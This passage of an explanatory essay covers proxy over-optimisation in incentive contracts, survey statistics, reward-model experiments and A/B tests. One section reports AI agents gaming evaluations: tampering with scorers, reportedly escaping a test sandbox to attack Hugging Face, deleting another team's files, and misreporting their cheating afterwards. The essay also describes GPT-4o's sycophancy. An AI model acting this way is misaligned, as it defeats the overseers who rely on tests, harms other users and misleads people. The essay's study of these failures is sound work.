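Here B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, B₂ is the same for thinking skills, and s is how much effort on thinking skills the teacher drops for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. If s is ½ and B₁ = B₂ = 1, the best reward is 0.5, half of what it would be if the two kinds of teaching did not compete for effort. If thinking skills are worth twice as much as basic skills, the best reward is zero. If they are worth more than that, it is negative, and the school would pay teachers to lower their test scores if it could do so sensibly. Errors in the test weaken the best reward further, but no improvement in the test can raise it above the value this formula gives.

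Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a case in which any bonus for measured performance does harm. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a job done with no care is worthless. On a fixed wage, the builder is willing to work a certain number of hours and does not mind how they are divided between speed and care, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes the builder put every hour into speed. A fixed wage is therefore best even if the builder does not mind risk. Real builders usually have some pride in their work and a reputation to protect, so a small bonus would probably do less harm than in the model.

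Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of American electronics companies, which sold through their own employees in some districts and through independent agents in others. The difficulty of measuring an individual's sales best predicted the use of employees, whose incentives are usually weaker. In fast food, the owner of a franchised restaurant kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, before costs, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive pay. The company needed its manager to look after the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure from month to month.

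They suggest two other ways to protect the unmeasured part of a job. An employer can forbid competing activities instead of rewarding the desired one, which is useful when the ban is easier to enforce than the desired activity is to measure. It can also put the measurable tasks in one job and the unmeasurable tasks in another, with strong incentives only in the first. For a feed, that would mean giving the people who judge the quality of posts no bonus that depends on engagement. But this helps only if the tasks can be separated, and a single change to a ranking formula affects both engagement and quality.

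### A precise measure of the wrong thing

The loss from rewarding a poorly chosen measure depends on which actions raise it. Gibbons models this, drawing on work by the economist George Baker. To adapt the model to a feed, suppose an engineering team can improve the match between posts and users' interests, or send more insistent notifications. Each activity raises clicks by one unit per unit of effort, and the team gets a reward of b per click. Effort x on either activity costs ½x², so the team puts effort b into each. Better matching is worth 1 per unit to users. The table gives the total gain, after the cost of effort, when notifications are useless and when they do harm worth ½ per unit.

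| Reward per click (b) | Total gain if notifications are useless | Total gain if they do harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

A reward aimed at matching alone would gain 0.5, so the best reward for clicks achieves at most half of that. Doubling the best strength eliminates the gain in both columns. The calculation doesn't include the variance V, and a more accurate count of clicks wouldn't change the result. Managers would benefit from knowing how much of a rise in clicks came from notifications and how those notifications affected users, which goal monitoring is meant to find out.

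In the general model, the best bonus rate is

b = (|f| / |g|) × cos θ

The list f gives each activity's effect on the goal, and the list g gives its effect on the measure. Drawn as arrows, f and g have lengths |f| and |g| and meet at an angle θ. By rewarding the measure, the employer can get a share of the possible gain equal to cos² θ, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

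The correlation between a measure and the goal is a poor guide to this angle. Gibbons gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the company's share price, which rise and fall together with the business cycle. A manager who gets a bonus for earnings may still neglect work that pays off later. Clicks and satisfaction could likewise both rise during a football tournament, but their correlation would not predict what happens to satisfaction when engineers raise clicks by other means. An experiment that changes the ranking and measures both is much more informative.

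Two cases in Gibbons's survey fit the model well. Sears paid its car-repair mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary work, and California prepared to close the shops. Sears could measure the profits accurately, so more precise measurement would not have helped. It abolished the commission in 1992. In the other case, output rose when a company that fits car windscreens switched from salaries to payment per job. Gürtler identifies the company as Safelite, which tracked its workers with an elaborate computer system. Fitting a windscreen is a narrow task that is easy to inspect, so Safelite could combine strong incentives with close monitoring.

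### Where to spend the money

An employer who decides to measure more still has to choose what to measure and in how much detail. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (Li and Yang, 2018) studies an employer who already has a lot of raw data, such as recorded calls from a call centre, and pays to turn it into ratings, which cost more the finer they are.

Coarse ratings can work surprisingly well. In one of their examples, most of the benefit comes from having any sensible rating at all. Each recording has a score for how strongly it indicates effort, and the scores are spread evenly over a range. By their formula, the lowest expected wage bill that still makes the agent work hard is 27 units with two ratings ("satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory"), 25 with three, and never below 24 however many there are.

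For jobs with several tasks, Li and Yang conclude that spending on assessing a task should rise with the agent's tendency to neglect it. A company that runs a feed should therefore measure most carefully whatever the optimiser has most to gain by sacrificing. If arguments get many replies, for example, the company should look hardest at how users feel after arguments. However, Li and Yang warn that their assumption about costs may not fit experiments well, because it concerns processing data that the employer already has. A company that wants to know whether its users are satisfied usually has to collect new data, and it needs statistics to work out how much.

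### Checking many choices against the same data

Suppose that a company has survey answers from n randomly chosen users and uses them to check k ideas, each time estimating the share of some group that is satisfied. It wants a 95% chance that none of the k estimates is wrong by more than one percentage point. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, puts the chance that a single estimate misses by more than t at no more than 2 × exp(−2nt²). The chance that at least one of k estimates misses is at most k times as large. If the company fixes all k checks beforehand, a sample of

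n = ln(40k) / (2t²)

is therefore enough. Because each additional answer reduces the chance of a miss exponentially, the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of k.

This reasoning fails if the company uses the results of earlier checks to decide what to check next. Even if each check can only pass or fail, there are two possible second checks, four possible third checks and so on. After k rounds, the company could have run any of about 2ᵏ checks, and the sample has to be large enough for all of them. The required sample size grows with the logarithm of that number, so it grows roughly in proportion to k.

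| Number of checks | Answers needed if the company fixes the checks beforehand | Answers needed if each check depends on earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| 100 | 41,000 | 365,000 |
| 10,000 | 64,000 | 35 million |

A team that builds a surrogate from whichever behaviours correlate with satisfaction in its survey, and then validates it on the same survey, can mistake chance for evidence. Suppose the survey covers 10,000 users and the team has 100 signals that are coin flips, unrelated to satisfaction. By chance, each signal will have a correlation with satisfaction of about 0.008 in this sample, some positive and some negative. An analyst reverses the negative ones and adds all 100 together. The sum's covariance with satisfaction is about 100 times that of a single signal, but its standard deviation is only about 10 times as large, so its correlation with satisfaction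 is about 0.08. That is eight standard errors from zero and looks like overwhelming evidence, but the correlation would vanish on new users.

In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues began a line of work that reduces the problem by adding random noise to each answer. The noise hides the influence of any single person in the sample, so an analyst who sees only the noisy answers cannot learn enough about the sample's quirks to tailor later questions to them. Each answer still leaks a little information, but the leaks partly cancel, so for k adaptive checks, both the noise and the sample size needed to keep it tolerable grow only with √k. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 would multiply the required sample by ten instead of a hundred. The constants in the proofs are large, so the method helps only when there are many checks.

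Dwork and colleagues also proposed a *reusable holdout*, meaning a reserved set of data rather than a group of users. The analyst works freely on one set of data, and a program checks each result against the reserved set. When the two roughly agree, the program returns the analyst's own figure, which reveals almost nothing about the reserved data. The amount of reserved data needed therefore depends mainly on how often the two disagree.

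These figures are all for the worst case, and a team that compares a few sensible formulas will overfit far less. Companies that run A/B tests also collect new data for every test, as Instagram's automatic tuner does for every setting it tries. Reusing data matters more for slow, expensive measures of the goal, such as a yearly survey or a set of human ratings, because teams are tempted to consult them repeatedly.

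### How many answers it takes to notice a decline

Fresh data avoids the reuse problem but may require enormous samples. A common rule for comparing two groups is

n = 16σ² / δ²

where n is the number of people in each group, σ² is the variance of the answers and δ is the difference the company wants to detect. The number 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

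Suppose that 60% of users say they are satisfied. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is then 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. To detect a fall of half a percentage point, the company needs 16 × 0.24 / 0.005², or about 154,000 answers per group. If only 2% of users reply to the survey, it has to ask nearly 8 million people in each group. Detecting a fall of 0.1 percentage points takes 3.8 million answers per group, because an effect one-fifth the size needs 25 times the sample. Few companies could run a survey of that size for every change.

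A guardrail does not solve this, because a change that lowers the guarded metric by 0.1 points passes a half-point limit as easily as a harmless change does. Fifty such drops would total 5 points if their effects add up, even though every launch passed. Gibbons describes a similar problem with a bonus for passing a yearly target, which gives a worker no reason to continue once the target is met.

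With a holdout, the company can look for the total effect of its launches instead. The table shows how many answers per group it needs after a given number of launches.

| Launches since the holdout began | Combined fall | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 points | 3.8 million |
| 5 | 0.5 points | 154,000 |
| 10 | 1 point | 38,000 |
| 25 | 2.5 points | 6,100 |
| 50 | 5 points | 1,500 |

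After 50 launches, about 3,000 survey answers across the two groups are enough. Checking each launch separately would have taken 384 million answers and produced two or three false alarms even if all the launches were harmless. But the company finds out late and does not learn which launches were responsible. It could then reverse half of them for some users and survey again, which would take about 6,100 answers per group if the harm is evenly spread. A holdout can also miss harmful launches if gains from other launches offset the harm.

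A company that knows which group of users to survey needs far fewer answers. An average fall of 0.1 points could come from a fall of 10 points among 1% of users, such as teenagers who use the app late at night. If the share of satisfied users in that group was the same as in the whole user base beforehand, a survey of the group needs only 384 answers for each version of the feed. This is a statistical version of Li and Yang's advice. But the company has to choose the group before it sees the data, because searching the results for a group that did badly would be another case of adaptive reuse.

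### Why no fixed ratio follows

Different kinds of optimisation strength call for different amounts of checking, so the results above do not support a single rule such as one person checking for every ten optimising. The value of precision grows with the square of the bonus rate. The sample needed for k adaptive checks on the same data grows with k or √k. When more launches push in the same harmful direction, their total effect is easier to detect, so the company needs fewer answers to find the problem, but by then it has done more damage.

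The amount of checking a wider search needs depends on the proxy's errors. If the errors are normal and independent of the goal, as in the best-of-n model, the company mainly needs to correct its estimate of the gain. If the errors are heavy-tailed or depend on the goal, it has to measure the goal on the options the search selects.

Collecting more data cannot reveal harm before it appears. If a company makes one launch a week, each launch eventually lowers satisfaction by 0.1 points, and the harm takes half a year to show, then the launches made before even a perfect survey could detect a change will lower satisfaction by 2.6 points in total. The company could launch less often or look for a surrogate measure that shows the harm sooner. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that a system twice as fast needs updates twice as often assumes that the designer can see the current state of the world,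 which the delay prevents.

Discovering harm late does more damage when the harm is irreversible. If a bad ranking change annoys people for a month but they recover once it is withdrawn, a company can reasonably launch first and rely on a holdout. If users leave for good, or pupils spend a school year on exercises that teach them little, withdrawal does not undo the loss. Such changes call for a check on a small group before launch, even when the optimisation is weak. The calculation also assumes that someone would withdraw a harmful change. In the economic models, the principal who receives the measurement can always change b, but in a company the analyst who finds the decline may have no such power, in which case the measurement is of little use.

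More frequent checking gives optimisers who work towards passing the check more chances to get a harmful change through. Suppose that a team may launch a change only if a survey finds no significant fall in satisfaction, and that the survey has the usual 80% chance of catching a harmful change. One harmful change has a 20% chance of passing. If the team tries five equally harmful versions, with a fresh survey for each, the chance that at least one passes is 67%, and with ten versions it is 89%. This can happen without cheating, since the team may believe that it is fixing the problem between attempts. The team may also discover that users report higher satisfaction when the survey appears after a funny video, which raises the score without making anyone more satisfied.

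At that point the survey has become another proxy. A larger survey would catch more harmful versions but would do nothing about the funny videos. The company needs a measure of the goal that the team does not tune against. It can consult that measure only occasionally, because each decision that depends on it gives the team another chance to learn what passes.

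## Laboratory experiments on over-optimisation, and one deployed chatbot

In a laboratory, researchers can measure the goal as often as they like, because they choose what counts as the goal. Most of these experiments use language models, which engineers commonly tune with a *reward model*, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. The score is a proxy for what people would prefer. Checking it against real people at every step is expensive, because each accurate check takes many human judgements.

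In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing the people with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these choices. The gold model's score was the goal, and a smaller model's score was the proxy. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the smaller models had 3 million to 3 billion.

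They optimised the proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n*, a language model writes n answers to a question and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. *Reinforcement learning* changes the model step by step so that answers with high proxy scores become more likely.

### The curves

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation strength by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, between the optimised model and the original. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier an answer has become and averages this over the optimised model's answers. For best-of-n there is a formula, with natural logarithms:

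KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With 1,000 answers to choose from, KL is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, which means that a typical chosen answer has become about 370 times likelier. With 60,000 answers, KL is 10.0. The curves are simpler in terms of the square root of KL, called d, which is 2.43 for 1,000 answers and 3.16 for 60,000. The average gold score, counted from the original model's average, followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

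reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β measures how strongly the curve bends down. The table applies the best-of-n formula to two invented proxies, both with α = 1. Scores are in standard deviations of the gold score.

| Answers searched | d | Gold score if β = 0.2 | Gold score if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
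| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 1.22 | 0.40 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 0.16 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, which corresponds to about 1,400 answers for the better proxy and 43 for the worse one. A modest difference in β therefore greatly changes how many answers one can sample before the gold score starts to fall. The score then falls back to its starting level at twice the peak's d, compared with 2.7 times under reinforcement learning.

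Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had searched at most 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had. They warn against using KL to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL to produce the same gain or damage.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, and their gold scores peaked later. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. The size of the model being optimised mattered less. Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters,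 although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Penalising KL is a common precaution against over-optimisation, but in this experiment it worked like stopping training early. The penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal failure, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, but this stops being true when the answers get very long.

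The rise and fall also appears in newer methods that tune the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used the judgements of another language model, GPT-4, as the goal. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The evidence for a peak is therefore stronger than the evidence for either formula. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

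### How many comparisons a wider search needs

A company need not rely on one proxy throughout. It can stop k times along the way, collect fresh judgements of the current model's answers and train a new reward model each time. Gao and colleagues calculate what this would achieve if every round followed the same curve and the distances d added up. The gold score under reinforcement learning would be

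d(α − β log d + β log k)

The formula peaks at a value of d proportional to k, so doubling the number of rounds would let the model move twice as far before the peak. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule for how often to update a proxy. The formula is only a prediction, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. Retraining also does not reduce regressional failure, which they associate with α.

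Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a model should move for a given number of comparisons, M. In their theory, the gold scores of possible answers follow a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about any others, so no method can do better than to pick the best of those 2M. Separately, a divergence of K limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations. Leaving constants aside, the achievable gain grows with

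√(the smaller of log M and K)

Moving much further than K = log M therefore brings no benefit and may do harm. In best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the number of answers worth searching can grow at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. It may have to grow more slowly. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain is achievable with a method that compares every pair in a fixed set of answers, so doubling the number of answers takes four times as many comparisons. By these bounds, getting the full benefit of searching twice as many answers takes between two and four times as many comparisons.

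They tested the effect of M, the number of comparisons used to train a proxy, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the search width with the highest gold score. Among the smallest proxies, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and only the tests with larger proxies and error-free labels clearly favoured the square root. Either way, the returns diminish severely. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

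This rule covers how much goal data an organisation needs to build a proxy. The organisation would need further data to check the proxy afterwards. The theory assumes normally distributed goal values, and Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human judges.

### Why the goal turns down, and a rule for stopping

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied much smaller systems, in which a computer can calculate the true reward exactly. In some, an agent crosses a grid to reach an exit, sometimes along a cliff from which it may slip. Others had random or tree-shaped connections between their states. For each system, the researchers drew two random reward functions, called one the true reward, and blended the two in varying proportions to make proxies that ranged from nearly right to unrelated. They increased optimisation strength by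 shrinking the agent's bonus for unpredictable behaviour.

The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. This figure includes tiny falls and depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail. It does show that a fall is common but not inevitable, even when nobody designs the proxy to fail.

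Their explanation is geometric. Each way of behaving is a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function gives the direction in which reward rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, following the proxy inside the solid raises both. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to move along it, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

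An invented feed with sessions of at most ten minutes shows how this happens. A minute of news is worth 2 to the user and brings 1 click, while a minute of gossip is worth 1 and brings 2 clicks. Starting from an empty session, the steepest way to raise clicks is to add two minutes of gossip for every minute of news. The session is full at 3.3 minutes of news and 6.7 of gossip, with 16.7 clicks and a value of 13.3 to the user. After that, clicks can rise only if gossip replaces news. Ten minutes of gossip bring 20 clicks, but the value falls to 10.

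Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this. The designer supplies an upper limit θ on the angle between proxy and goal, which is much like the angle in Gibbons's model of bonuses. The optimiser stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved drops below sin θ times its gain in the steepest direction. In the example, the angle is 37 degrees, so the threshold is 60% of the steepest gain. Clicks rise at the steepest rate until the session is full, then at 32% of that rate. The optimiser therefore stops when the session fills, which is the best point on its path.

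In their experiments the rule prevented every fall, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The rule guards against a fall in every goal within the angle θ, including goals that nobody has. For instance, if users of the invented feed cared only about gossip, that goal would lie within 37 degrees, and stopping would leave them with a value of 6.7 instead of 10. The loss tends to be smaller when θ is small. An organisation could estimate θ by comparing the proxy with a costly evaluation such as expert judgement, but if it set θ too low, the guarantee would no longer hold.

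### How far the results carry over to organisations

The gold model is a stand-in for human preferences. Gao and colleagues give sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top-scoring answer out of ten is "A sponge", which the gold model scores at 0.48. Out of 100, it is a rambling answer about a tornado, which the gold model scores at −0.34. Out of 30,000, it is a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles, which the gold model scores at 0.55, higher than the sponge. People would presumably prefer the sponge, so a curve based on their judgements could turn down earlier than the published ones. Gold and proxy models may also share mistakes, which would hide some of the damage.

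The bigger difference is how easily the goal can be measured. Aouad and colleagues evaluated their proxies on 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions, so they got over a million readings of the goal using only some computing time. A company may need millions of survey answers to detect one small fall in satisfaction. The gold model also responds at once, and its scoring stays the same whatever it reads, whereas the tastes of a feed's users change. The researchers could also stop at the peak without losing revenue. Their experiments make it likely that many proxies have a peak, but a company cannot take the values of α and β from a laboratory, and it may have only a few noisy measurements to estimate its own.

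### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had no gold model to consult when it updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The release began on 24 April 2025 and reached all users the next day, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

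The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including better use of user feedback, recent data and the chatbot's memory of past conversations. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published earlier the same week, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

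Before launch, the new version generally did well in offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the company's A/B tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new reward signal also used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A good result could therefore show that the model had learned to give answers people liked, but not whether those answers were good for them.

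The judgements of expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, came closer to an independent measure of the goal. Some testers said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy.

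The company then had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". At the time, the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and a tester who disliked the model's personality had no comparable power. The testers' impressions were also vague. A specific finding of sycophancy might have stopped the launch even under the old rules.

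By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could reverse the update this quickly because the fault was obvious within days and the old model was still available.

Afterwards, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and to letting concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases and promised to announce even subtle updates. It also said it would change how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, though this is harder to measure than a thumbs-up. OpenAI did not say in either account who would decide whether a concern is serious enough to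 block a launch.

Both accounts come from OpenAI, and neither gives figures for the test results or the increase in sycophancy. The company also describes its explanation as an early assessment. Engineers changed the mix of reward signals, so the episode, unlike the laboratory curves, does not show what happens when someone optimises one fixed proxy harder. Changing that mix is more like changing the weights in a feed.

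### How often current agents cheat

Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial failure when they published their curves, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose. They warned that the curves might break down once models could. By 2026, models were trying to. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

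The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on more ordinary tasks, covering 20 models in 25 scenarios. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself, and cheating includes tampering with the scorer or reaching the target in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted 9,100 megabytes of files that another team was still using. The table gives some of the results as of early December 2026, with the Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 figures as Faisal reports them.

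| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since the margin of error for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The large differences show that heavily optimised models need not cheat often. But nobody outside the companies knows which proxies each developer optimised, or how strongly, so the figures cannot show whether stronger optimisation leads to more cheating. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the test.

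Measured rates of cheating also depend on how closely someone looks. Britain's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an automated monitor that reads all of each model's reasoning and actions. The institute treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated and that, when the institute asked them afterwards, they called the behaviour wrong less than half the time. Asking a model whether it cheated is therefore a poor substitute for reading the record of what it did.

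*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of each of 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When given no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved 26.1% honestly, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. An earlier audit by NIST, the American standards agency, had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a benchmark of such tasks. The 37.1% and 0.3% figures are not directly comparable, because the logs include failed attempts, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

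Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the instructions. The models also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the computers that ran the test, so a monitor that detected only web searches would have overstated the improvement.

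## Companies' own experiments on feeds and advertising

A platform has no gold model to score its launches, but it can run an *A/B test*, in which a computer randomly assigns users to the current version of the product or a changed one, and the platform compares what they do. With enough users, chance differences between the groups become small, so any larger difference in behaviour probably comes from the change.

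### From a test result to a launch

Before the test, the team picks success metrics, which it hopes to raise, and guardrail metrics. Teams at the music service Spotify seldom base a decision on a single metric, according to Schultzberg in *When Proxy Metrics Break*. *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* (2024), also from Spotify, gives a rule for combining them. A team may launch if at least one success metric has risen significantly, every guardrail metric has passed its test and no metric has become significantly worse. The experiment must also show no fault, such as one group being much larger than random assignment should produce.

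A change passes a guardrail only if the test rules out a fall larger than the limit. Suppose the limit is a fall of 0.5 percentage points in the share of users who keep their subscription, and a test estimates a fall of 0.2 points with a margin of error of 0.4 either way. The estimated fall is not statistically significant, because the range includes zero. But the true fall could be 0.6 points, so the change fails until a larger test rules out a fall of more than 0.5. A team therefore cannot get a harmful change through by running a small, noisy test.

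Requiring a change to pass several tests calls for a larger experiment. For example, a good change might be tested on one success metric and nine guardrails, with each test having an 80% chance of reaching the right answer. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten do so is only 11%. Raising that combined chance to 80% requires about 98% for each test, which takes roughly twice as many users.

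A launch rule doesn't help if the success metric improves when the product gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug made the search results very poor. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ordinary results were worse.

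Kohavi and colleagues explain the paradox by splitting the number of queries into its parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

Random assignment fixes the number of users in an A/B test, so total queries depend on sessions per user and queries per session. A good search engine brings people back more often, which raises sessions per user, but it also lets them finish each search sooner, which tends to lower queries per session. Suppose each user normally has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, for a total of 20 queries. If a bug cuts sessions to 9.8 and raises queries per session to 2.25, the total rises to about 22 even though users are returning less often. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend judging a search engine by sessions per user.

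Sessions per user is hard to move, as Meta also found with Instagram. Running tests for longer at Bing did little to narrow the margin of error on this metric, because the differences between heavy and light users kept growing. To get a more precise answer, a company has to include more users or measure something else.

### Surrogates and the condition they need

Many companies measure a proxy instead of the outcome they care about. Spotify usually cares most about whether users stay for the long term, which takes months to observe, so its teams look for early behaviour that predicts retention, such as liking a song. Schultzberg estimates that a team with a good proxy can run a dozen experiments in the time it takes to measure retention once.

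Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early measures into one prediction of a long-term outcome. An analyst uses historical data that include both the early measures and the long-term outcome to calculate the average outcome for each pattern of early behaviour. The analyst then uses these averages to predict the outcome for each person in a new experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the treatment and control groups' average predictions.

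They tried this on a job-training programme in California. Using employment in the first year and a half as the surrogate, they estimated the programme's effect on employment over nine years with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct measurement. The error is smaller because the prediction leaves out much of the chance variation in people's later employment.

The estimate is right only if the change affects the long-term outcome solely through the early measures, so that people with the same early measures do equally well later whether or not they got the new version. The historical relation between the early measures and the long-term outcome must also hold in the new experiment.

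A product team can easily break this condition. Suppose that 80% of users who like a song in their first week still subscribe six months later, compared with 60% of those who do not. A designer makes the like button pulse, and the share of users who like a song rises from 30% to 36%. The index predicts that retention will rise by 1.2 percentage points (6% of users times a difference of 20 points). But if the extra likes come from people who tapped only because the button moved, retention does not change. The share of likers who stay falls to 77%, so a like becomes a weaker predictor of retention.

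Schultzberg has seen changes in real experiments raise a proxy by 20% while barely moving the long-term metric, which is causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms. Unwanted likes might even drive users away by filling their libraries with songs they do not care for.

Schultzberg advises designing changes to improve the long-term outcome and using the proxy only to check whether they worked. This is sensible for human designers, who know why they made a change, such as making a button pulse. An automatic tuner that tries thousands of settings has no intentions for this advice to guide, so it will find whatever raises the proxy.

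### Learning from past experiments

A company with a large archive of A/B tests can check whether its surrogates would have led to the right decisions. Zhang, Zhao, Le and Kallus did this in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests at Netflix* (2023). They used data from the first 14 days of each test to predict the effect at day 63 for 1,098 tested versions. The prediction and the direct measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

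That figure makes the method look better than it is, since many of the agreements are probably on versions where neither measure detected an effect. Among versions that the 63-day results would have favoured launching, the surrogate identified between 65% and 79%. Missing the rest may be acceptable if results arrive seven weeks sooner. Netflix also chose a favourable surrogate, early readings of the long-term outcome itself, and 63 days is still short for a subscription that may last years.

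Companies also use their archives of past experiments to choose new proxies. They look for short-term metrics where the effects correlate, across experiments, with the effects on the long-term metric. This method can mislead because both effects are measured on the same users. A group that happens to contain more enthusiasts will score higher on both metrics, even if the change being tested did nothing.

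Suppose that across many experiments, the true effects on two metrics are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the noise in the two metrics has a correlation of 0.6, the estimated effects will have a correlation of 0.48, all of it from noise. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou, Ejdemyr and Kallus, 2024) shows that adding more experiments does not remove this bias. An analyst has to use data on individual users to estimate the covariance of the noise, then subtract it from the covariance of the estimated effects.

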